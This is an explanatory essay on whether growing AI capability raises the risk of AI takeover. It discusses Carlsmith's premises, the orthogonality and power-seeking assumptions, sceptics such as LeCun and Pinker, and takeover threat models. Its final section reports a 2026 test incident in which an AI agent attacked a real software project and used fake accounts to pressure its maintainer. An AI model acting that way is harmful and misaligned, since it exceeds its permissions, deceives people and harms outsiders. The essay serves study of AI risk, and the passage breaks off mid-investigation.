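# Does growing AI capability raise the risk of an AI takeover? The linking assumptions and the arguments against them

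## What do capability, common sense and takeover mean, and what links them?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised a version of this worry in the early decades of computing, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Experts disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

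Much of the disagreement concerns the step from "AI becomes more capable" to "takeover becomes more likely". Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, state the simple view that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. This is close to obvious when criminals use AI as a tool, since they can do more harm with a better one. But a takeover also requires a system that acts against people, and we can't tell how a system will act from its abilities alone. The linking assumptions are the premises that fill this gap. Stating them requires a few terms that people confuse in everyday speech and in some of the research.

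### Capability and propensity

A locksmith can open most of the front doors in her town but never burgles a house. Her skill is a capability, which is what a person or system can do when it tries. Her honesty is a propensity, which is what a person or system tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. More training in locks would make her a more dangerous burglar if she ever turned to burglary, but it doesn't indicate whether she will.

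AI researchers make the same distinction. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated test, and uses that term instead of "intelligence", which has no agreed definition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, including biases, personality-like traits and value alignment. Propensities need a different kind of measurement from capabilities. In a standard test of ability, the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to the difficulty of the task. But too much or too little of a tendency such as risk aversion can cause failure, so the propensity model has a lower and an upper bound, with success most likely between them. A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes how testers can shift a model along a scale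 from −3 to +3 through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The same model can therefore show quite different tendencies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also draws this distinction. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must consider risks from a model's capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and from its propensities, such as misalignment with human intent. A misaligned system has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would reject.

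Not every source separates capability from propensity. Grey and Segerie list power-seeking under "dangerous capabilities", next to the ability to replicate. Being able to seek power is a capability, but seeking it is a propensity, and anyone who infers the propensity from the capability has skipped the step in dispute.

Words like "try", "want" and "goal" do not imply that a system has feelings. In *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goal-oriented behaviour means only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. A chess program that keeps playing toward a win whatever its opponent does meets that definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* cautions that, without a good theory of how a model works inside, an output that looks like an attempt to avoid shutdown is weak evidence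 that the model intends to avoid it.

### Three kinds of common sense

Suppose someone asks a household robot to empty the fridge before the family goes on holiday. A sensible response draws on knowledge of how the world works, what people mean, and what they would object to. The robot has to know that milk spoils in two weeks and mustard doesn't, and that the speaker only wants the perishable food gone. It also has to know that she would be horrified if it threw out the insulin she keeps in the fridge, even though she never thought to mention it.

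All three are kinds of knowledge rather than motives. A con artist needs all of them, because he has to know how banks work, what his victim will take his words to mean and which requests would arouse suspicion. For the same reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "theory of mind", the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning, among the capabilities that could help a system escape human control. MIRI applies the point to ethics, arguing that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values.

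Better common sense removes one kind of failure. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of alignment, recalls the "literal genie" of the 2010s, an AI that follows a specification even where common sense would depart from it. Researchers who work on language models now often dismiss that idea. As robots learn more, they become less likely to throw out the insulin through ignorance, but a robot that knows about the insulin and discards it anyway has a different defect. The argument therefore depends partly on whether the training that supplies the knowledge also supplies the motive to act on it.

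### What counts as a takeover

The definition of takeover does not require extinction. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes: extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Even the last and mildest outcome would be a takeover if it lasted and happened against human wishes. The paper excludes that outcome from its definition of existential risk, so its estimates measure something different from the risk of takeover.

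A takeover also does not require a single dominant machine. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no one human or institution rules it. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position.

Misuse is a separate danger. If a general uses obedient AI to seize a country, that is a coup by the general rather than a takeover by AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks misuse deserves more attention. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would confer and the dangerous technologies it would put within reach. He argues that people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether. His argument links capability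 to catastrophe without any of the assumptions about AI motives, but the catastrophe is not an AI takeover.

Carlsmith observes that accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns also differ from power-seeking in that their damage is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. He therefore expects people to contain ordinary malfunctions before they reach an existential scale, but is less sure they would contain a power-seeking system in time.

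Policy documents favour the phrase "loss of control", which is broader than "takeover". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to AI systems that actively undermine control and to societies that passively cede it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, with no AI gaining it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes an overt takeover from an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms erode institutions until a shock causes collapse. Greater capability might well hasten these slower processes, but they need a separate argument because they don't depend on an AI system that wants power.

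### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the most widely discussed statement of the case for concern while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He asked what would have to be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, and the table uses the labels given to them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument. The right-hand column shows what each premise is about.

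| Premise | Claim | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems | Capability, plus a disposition to plan |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | Economics |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Propensity and the state of safety engineering |
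| Power-seeking | Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | Propensity |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power | Capability, measured against opposition |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | Values |

Only two of Carlsmith's six premises are mainly about capability, and one of those, Possibility, involves more than skill. It describes systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. A system could, at least in principle, have the skills without the planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI"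 that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals in it.

Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities of 65% to Possibility, 80% to Incentives, 40% to Alignment difficulty and 65% to Power-seeking, each conditional on the premises before it. With the last two premises included, the total was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Someone who kept his other original figures but was certain that powerful AI was coming would put the total at only about 8% (5% divided by 0.65), because the estimate also depends on the other premises.

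Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of his premises can understate the risk. People tend to avoid giving any single premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises lowers the result, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. The multiplication is also valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits his purpose of testing them one at a time, but multiplying the probabilities of those claims would give the wrong answer.

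Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise contains every assumption linking capability to destruction. Humanity survives if either premise fails. The first would fail if science stalled or governments banned AI research. The second would fail if the systems' goals kept them from destroying humanity, or if people could reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals.

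### The argument as a product

For the question of what capability does to risk, a division into three factors is more useful than either list:

P(takeover) = P(able) × P(some try, if able) × P(they succeed, if they try)

"Able" here means strong enough that an attempt would be a serious threat. Whether the attempt succeeds also depends on the opposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The environment mostly affects whether an attempt succeeds, because a system with access to cloud computing and permission to move money can get further than a customer-service chatbot.

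In an invented example, the chance of ability is 50%, the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance of success is 40%, so the chance of takeover is their product, 2%. AI then improves until the chance of ability is 90% and the chance of success is 80%. If the chance of an attempt stays at 10%, the risk rises to 7.2%. If better training has meanwhile cut the chance of an attempt to 2%, the risk falls from 2% to about 1.4%, although the systems are far stronger.

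Growing capability directly increases an AI's ability to take over, almost by definition. It also directly affects whether an attempt would succeed, but it can raise or lower that chance because defenders gain capability too. Carlsmith expects a world with such capable systems to have much better means of detecting and resisting them, including AI. Opinion divides on how capability affects the chance of an attempt. Bengio and colleagues cite experimental evidence that current systems become more prone to misalignment and deception as developers train them with more computing power. Thorstad holds that AI systems, much like people, apply the wrong lesson to new situations less often when they are more capable and have met a wider range of situations.

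The factors also interact. As Carlsmith notes, a system that plans well is unlikely to make a bid for power that it expects to fail. A misaligned system could therefore wait, then act once it is capable enough to expect success, with no change in its goals. Growing capability would not have this effect on an aligned system, because it would not be planning a bid for power.

### The linking assumptions

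The usual argument that growing capability raises takeover risk relies on six assumptions. The first four concern whether capable systems would attempt a takeover, the fifth concerns whether they would succeed, and the last concerns both.

1. Understanding does not bring good motives. A system can know what people mean and what they would object to, and still act otherwise.
2. Intelligence does not correct goals. A system with a bad final goal will not reason its way to a better one as it grows smarter. This leans on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
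3. Varied goals lead to power-seeking. Because survival and resources help with a wide range of goals (the claim known as instrumental convergence), many different systems will pursue them, and far enough to threaten human control.
4. Capable systems are goal-directed. They choose actions because those actions bring about a particular outcome, and they do so consistently enough to carry through a long plan.
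5. Intelligence gives enough power. Superior thinking can overcome human numbers, institutions, physical bottlenecks and whatever other AI systems stand on the human side.
6. Safety lags behind. Methods for shaping, checking and containing AI systems improve too slowly to offset what the systems gain in capability.

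## Is it inconsistent to expect superintelligence and deny that it is dangerous?

Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence, but he thinks fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that aims to give AI a better grasp of the physical world. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He has also said that they will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

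On 1 October 2026, Yann LeCun told *Fortune* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the article, "zero concerns" refers to recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, which he blames on bad engineering. Extinction is narrower than takeover, but he addressed takeover directly in Seoul on 12 October. He called it science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

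### Why the two beliefs are compatible

It is consistent to expect superintelligence and deny that it is dangerous, because both claims could be true. Superintelligent systems might exist without any of them trying to take control, or a few might try and people might stop them with the help of other AI. The definition of superintelligence allows either outcome because it covers only what a system can do. Similarly, many parents expect a child to grow stronger than they are, but few expect the child to attack them.

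It is consistent to expect superintelligence and deny that it is dangerous, unless one also believes that superintelligence would probably lead to a takeover. The six linking assumptions are the usual grounds for that belief, so LeCun needs to reject or seriously doubt at least one of them.

His view can be consistent and still be wrong. Parents have thousands of years of experience with children, but nobody has any experience with superintelligent machines. The strength of his view therefore depends on his reasons for doubting particular links.

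Those reasons are on record. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and LeCun's was among them. In their reconstruction he makes two main objections:

- Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and designers can control how an AI system behaves. This denies the third assumption, that varied goals lead to power-seeking.
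- AI will improve gradually, and society will improve its guardrails along the way, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. This denies the sixth assumption, that safety lags behind.

LeCun can less easily deny the fourth assumption, that capable systems are goal-directed. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which predict how the world will change if a system takes a given action. In the interview with Manyika, he says a person could give a system with such a model a desired end state, and the system would search for a series of actions to reach it. That is close to the definition of goal-directedness. He relies on guardrails in the design to keep such systems safe.

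On the fifth assumption, that intelligence gives enough power, he tells Manyika that people will still be the boss even if AI systems are better at research than they are. He compares this to a PhD adviser directing a student who may well be cleverer. But an adviser's authority depends on students who accept direction and a university that backs it. The comparison shows that a less intelligent party can direct a more intelligent one under those conditions, but it gives no independent reason to think that superintelligent systems would accept direction, which is the point in dispute.

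### "Not yet" and "not even then"

Sceptics about AI takeover give two kinds of reassurance, and the same person often gives both. The first, "not yet" scepticism, is the view that AI isn't powerful enough to be a threat, because today's systems are too limited or because superintelligence is far off or impossible. The second, "not even then" scepticism, is the view that superintelligence would be safe if it came.

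Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, gives a clear example of the first kind. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks many key innovations would still be needed, and that simply enlarging language models won't supply them. He also dismisses the idea that AI will bridge the gap by programming better versions of itself, calling it a trope dating from the 1960s. He does expect harm in the near future, mostly from reckless experiments that lead to cyberattacks.

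Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is sceptical for related reasons. In an October 2026 interview with *Libération*, which Cerf (2026) published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says the concept of superintelligence is not absurd but belongs to science fiction. He attributes to Hinton the argument that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, so they can reproduce it in silicon. According to this argument, they can then make as many copies as they like and pool what the copies learn, and the result grows exponentially into superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

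That verdict seems too sweeping, because companies already run many copies of a single trained model. His doubt about the first step is more persuasive, because neuroscientists are far from agreeing on how the brain learns. So is his doubt about the last step, because pooled learning need not grow exponentially. Even if Hinton's route fails, engineers might build a superintelligent system that works nothing like a brain.

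Part of LeCun's case is also a "not yet" argument. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that language models are "completely helpless" in the physical world. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he thought that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he made a similar point in Seoul, saying that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

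LeCun's Seoul remarks mix the two kinds of reassurance. His statement that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity is a "not yet" claim. According to 박, he also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, and that because AI evolves gradually across many fields, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. These are mostly "not even then" claims, since they are about how people would handle powerful AI as it arrived.

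| Sceptic | What the sceptic doubts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Newport | That anyone knows how to build superintelligence, or that it is possible | Not yet |
| Jordan | That reproducing and copying the brain's learning would lead to it | Not yet |
| LeCun, on present systems | That language models can reach human-level intelligence | Not yet |
| LeCun, on future systems | That capable systems will seek power, and that safety will lag behind | Not even then |

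Newport and Jordan question whether the capability will arrive at all, so they don't need to reject any of the six assumptions linking it to takeover risk.

### What rising capability does to each kind

The chance of a takeover can't be higher than the chance that AI becomes able to carry one out. Someone who puts that ability at 1% can therefore put takeover at 1% or less without any opinion about what AI systems will want or how well safety methods work. But this limit rises as AI becomes more capable. At 90% it offers almost no reassurance, and a sceptic who relied on it has to start examining the assumptions that link capability to takeover.

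This kind of scepticism also has a poor recent record. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached it in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

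LeCun has had to allow for results like these when he describes AI. At the VivaTech conference earlier in 2026, he presented language models as a technology for spreading knowledge rather than generating it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul he said that AI mostly reproduces what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development.

LeCun's main claim is about the physical world, so progress in mathematics doesn't refute it. A system can prove theorems and still be unable to tidy a kitchen. But AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to remove that limitation. If the company succeeds, LeCun will no longer be able to cite the limitation as one of his reasons for reassurance.

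"Not even then" scepticism is different because it concerns the probability of takeover *given* superintelligence. News that superintelligence is closer than people thought doesn't change that probability, but other evidence could. For example, if models began to seek power more often as they improved, the third assumption would look stronger. That would be evidence about their propensity to seek power, even though it appeared alongside new capability.

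So someone who expects great capability can use only the second kind of reassurance about the long run. LeCun can consistently say that nobody needs to fear a takeover this year because today's systems are too limited. He can't extend that argument to the machines he expects to surpass people, because by his own account they won't have those limits, so he has to rely on his claims about motives and safety engineering.

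### How small the remaining links must be

A worked example shows how much those claims have to support. The figures are purely illustrative and aren't LeCun's. Suppose someone has a 90% credence, or degree of belief, that superintelligence will arrive, and wants to keep the risk of takeover below 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that only a superintelligent system could take over. Then:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(all remaining links hold, given superintelligence)

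The last term must be below 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%. Suppose three links remain: the systems seek power, safety measures fail to prevent or catch it, and the attempt succeeds. If each has a 20% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. The risk of takeover is then about 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all three hold is 12.5% and the risk is about 11%.

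The next table adds a person who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely, as a "not yet" sceptic might, and a case in which superintelligence is certain.

| Chance of superintelligence | Takeover risk, three links at 20% | Takeover risk, three links at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 100% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

Someone who is unsure about every link can put the risk below 1% only if they think superintelligence is unlikely. If they come to expect superintelligence, their estimate rises from 0.6% to 11%, even if their views on motives and safety stay the same. For someone who strongly doubts all three links, the estimate also rises, but never above 0.8%.

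Someone who is 90% confident that superintelligence will arrive can keep the risk of takeover below 1% by strongly doubting just one of the three links. If that link has a 1% chance of holding, the other two can be certain. If all three are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 22% or lower. With six equally likely links, the figure is about 47%, which illustrates Carlsmith's warning that a long list of premises can understate the risk.

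Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further in September 2026, saying that there is "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday, according to Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. If he meant this literally and also expects superintelligence, he would have to be certain that the remaining links cannot all hold. No later evidence could change a probability of exactly zero, so it is more charitable to read the remark as emphasis.

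As with Carlsmith's premises, each figure has to be conditional on the links before it. For three claims A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Multiplying the unconditional chances gives the same answer if the three claims are independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligent systems would be very hard to align, and that all three claims hold if they are and none holds otherwise. Each claim then has a 20% chance of holding, and multiplying those chances gives 0.8%. But the claims hold or fail together, so the chance that all three hold is 20%. With a 90% credence in superintelligence, the risk of takeover is 18%.

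The mistake can also exaggerate the risk. If early attempts by AI systems to gain power led governments to lock down data centres, success would be less likely in the cases where systems seek power. Either way, a sceptic has to assess each link assuming that the earlier ones hold. For example, someone who is confident that safety measures will work in general still has to ask how well they would work on superintelligent systems that were already seeking power, which is a harder test.

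### Where experts' arguments divide

If the two sides disagree about the linking assumptions rather than about values, their arguments should reflect that. Truong and colleagues tested a similar idea in December 2025. They collected 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each speaker's conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated premises that the argument needed, and a third model combined the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of the 82 about existential risk, 43 were pessimistic, 26 were optimistic and 13 were neutral.

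The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, which gave 1,118 pairs. The models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of them. For each of these, they looked for the "root divergence", the earliest point at which the two lines of reasoning conflict. About 37% of the roots were claims about cause and effect, 27% were forecasts, 19% were differences over present or past facts, and 17% were differences over definitions. Moral claims made up about 15% of the premises in these arguments but only about 1% of the roots, which suggests that both sides agree that human extinction would be bad.

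In the causal disagreements, optimists tended to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists tended to see it as something that emerges from training and can surprise its makers. The three largest themes were the basic nature of the risk, the path of the technology, and whether human control and safeguards work. Disagreements about the technology's path mostly concern "not yet". Those about control and safeguards bear on "not even then", because they include whether safety measures will hold against advanced AI.

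The study compares LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. In the models' analysis, their disagreement comes down to a single point. LeCun holds that design can control AI behaviour, while Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The analysis did not rely on a disagreement about whether machines can become highly intelligent.

Some caution is needed with the percentages because the 1,118 pairs come from only 69 arguments. Each optimistic argument appears in 43 pairs, so it can have a large effect on the totals. The categories are also blurry. For example, the models labelled the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy "factual", although it concerns machines that nobody has built. The finding that moral disagreement is nearly absent is safer, because reclassifying some causal claims as factual would not change it.

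According to the study, experiments and simulations could directly address some disagreements, such as those over the effects of regulation. Research could narrow the dispute over human control but not fully resolve it. The authors think evidence can do little to resolve the most basic disagreement, which is whether danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself.

### Responsible scepticism

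The philosopher Dan Williams defends a more cautious position, which he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but doubts that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among such sceptics. One general reason he gives for doubt is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history is such a claim.

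Williams is sympathetic to this scepticism, but he knows of no knockdown argument against the three predictions, so sceptics have to allow that the predictions might be true. He adds that the best objections suggest that AI will improve more slowly than predicted, and that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, but they don't give reason to doubt that AI is heading towards superintelligence.

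Slower progress would lower the risk of takeover mainly by weakening the sixth assumption, because safety researchers would have more time. A less powerful superintelligence would weaken the fifth. Neither would show that capable systems will have good motives, so a responsible sceptic who wants to put the risk below 1% still needs an argument about motives, or great confidence that people could contain systems with bad ones.

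## Would an AI with common sense do what people meant?

One popular argument offers good motives almost for free. Many stories about dangerous AI feature a machine that carries out an order to the letter and causes a disaster. According to the common-sense objection, a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to make that mistake. The objection has three steps:

1. A system able to take over would have to understand people very well, because it would have to predict, persuade and outmanoeuvre them.
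2. A system that understood people that well would know they did not intend a destructive reading of their instructions.
3. So it would not act on that reading.

If the objection is right, growing capability makes AI safer, because a system gets better at understanding what people mean as it learns more about them. The first linking assumption, that understanding does not bring good motives, would then be false.

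### Who makes the objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gives the best-known version. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, lists the stories he has in mind. In one, an AI whose job is to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. In a third, an AI whose goal is to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips.

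Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two assumptions he finds absurd. The first is that humans would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends, and writes that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. He also considers the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals part of intelligence.

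Richard Loosemore, who debated the point at length with AI safety writers in the 2010s, emphasized the first step more. He argued that a machine that couldn't distinguish making people happy from drugging them would also misunderstand most other subtle things, such as which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and so would never become powerful.

Loosemore also had in mind an AI that would check each plan against thousands of pieces of background knowledge at once, much as human vision combines many clues to settle on one interpretation of a scene. No single check would be decisive, so a monstrous plan would get through only if many checks failed together.

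Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible, calls this puzzle the "singularity paradox". The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines because they expect them to be too dumb to have common sense. Yampolskiy is far more worried about AI than Pinker is, so someone can recognize the paradox without accepting Pinker's conclusion.

### Knowing what people want is not wanting it

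The standard reply accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. AI safety writers often compare the AI to a genie that knows what you meant but doesn't care. Superintelligence would let the AI understand your wishes accurately, but something else would have to make it act on them.

The con artist who reads his victims well is one example of this gap, and contraception is a larger-scale one. People understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible.

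Pinker himself supplies the main premise of this reply. In his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, which repeats the argument, he also criticises people who assume that a clever machine would want to dominate. He writes that they confuse intelligence with motivation, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is a good point against the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, but it applies equally to the idea that intelligence brings a wish to do what people meant.

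Pinker could answer that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a smart machine would weigh the flooded town against the water level. That answer works only if the town's safety is one of the machine's goals. A chess program balances attack against defence skilfully, but it gives no weight to its opponent's feelings because nobody included them in its goals, and getting better at balancing wouldn't add them.

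The essay's genie comes from Norbert Wiener, who warned that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to decide as people would have, or in a way they would accept. Pinker treats this as a worry about literal-mindedness, but the warning also applies to a machine that understands its makers and decides differently.

Loosemore's design is harder to dismiss, because it uses the same knowledge to understand people and to choose plans. But a system that knows residents would hate a plan to flood the valley could either count that against the plan or treat it as a reason to keep the plan secret. How it uses this knowledge depends on how developers build and train it, so Loosemore's argument supports a particular design rather than a general claim about intelligence.

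AI safety writers argued that the obvious remedy, ordering the machine to do what we mean, would come too early to work. They expected developers to fix a system's goals when it still understood very little, and expected the system to improve itself from there. The early system couldn't understand the order, so programmers would have to spell out in code what counts as doing what people mean, and the system would keep any mistake they made. It would eventually understand the order better than its programmers did, but by then it would have other goals and no reason to change them.

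### What language models changed

Thorstad quotes a well-known story about a badly chosen goal from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. The system reads all the biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because testing millions of compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

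Real systems have made errors of this kind on a much smaller scale. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water. The agent put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view of them. It had only a score and some ways of raising it, with no concept of what a gardener wants.

Thorstad thinks such failures are a poor guide to future systems, given how language models behave. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, which the instruction had not ruled out. Its reply rejected the idea on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and reduce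 suffering, not to cause needless harm.

The test is good evidence that a language model can recognise a destructive reading of an order, which undermines the version of Russell's story in which the AI takes orders literally. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do. Thorstad asked the model directly about the objectionable plan, and it gave up nothing by refusing. During a long task, a model has to notice without prompting that a plan is objectionable, perhaps after the acceptable plans have failed.

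Language models also learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text, and they do so earlier than expected, long before they are powerful enough to threaten anyone. Developers no longer have to write "do what we mean" as a formula for a machine that can't understand language.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this should make people more optimistic. Earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to this, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get an evaluation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value. They said the hard part was getting it to act on that knowledge.

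Barnett replied that he hadn't accused them of predicting an ignorant superintelligence. He was arguing that developers can now consult a model's judgement and use it, which they couldn't do with knowledge hidden inside a machine that had already escaped their control.

Barnett seems right about the timing. If developers have a competent judge of human values early on, they can use it to train other systems and check their plans. But a system trained under a judge may learn to do good things or only to do things the judge approves of, and these differ wherever the judge makes mistakes. Language models have made it much easier to tell an AI what people want, but it is still unclear how reliably training makes an AI act on it.

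### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, produced unusually direct evidence on that question. The test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which an AI agent tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers ran two versions of the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

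Nearly all of this came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. The remaining run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, a volunteer with no connection to the test, refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

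The test conditions were more permissive than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In other words, the testers assumed a model would have the common sense to know that they would object to an attack on a stranger, much as the owner of the fridge assumes that nobody will throw out her insulin.

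### Did the model misunderstand?

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this because the evidence misled it, the incident was a mistake that a model with better judgement about its surroundings wouldn't repeat.

To check, AISI researchers replayed the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During a long task, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

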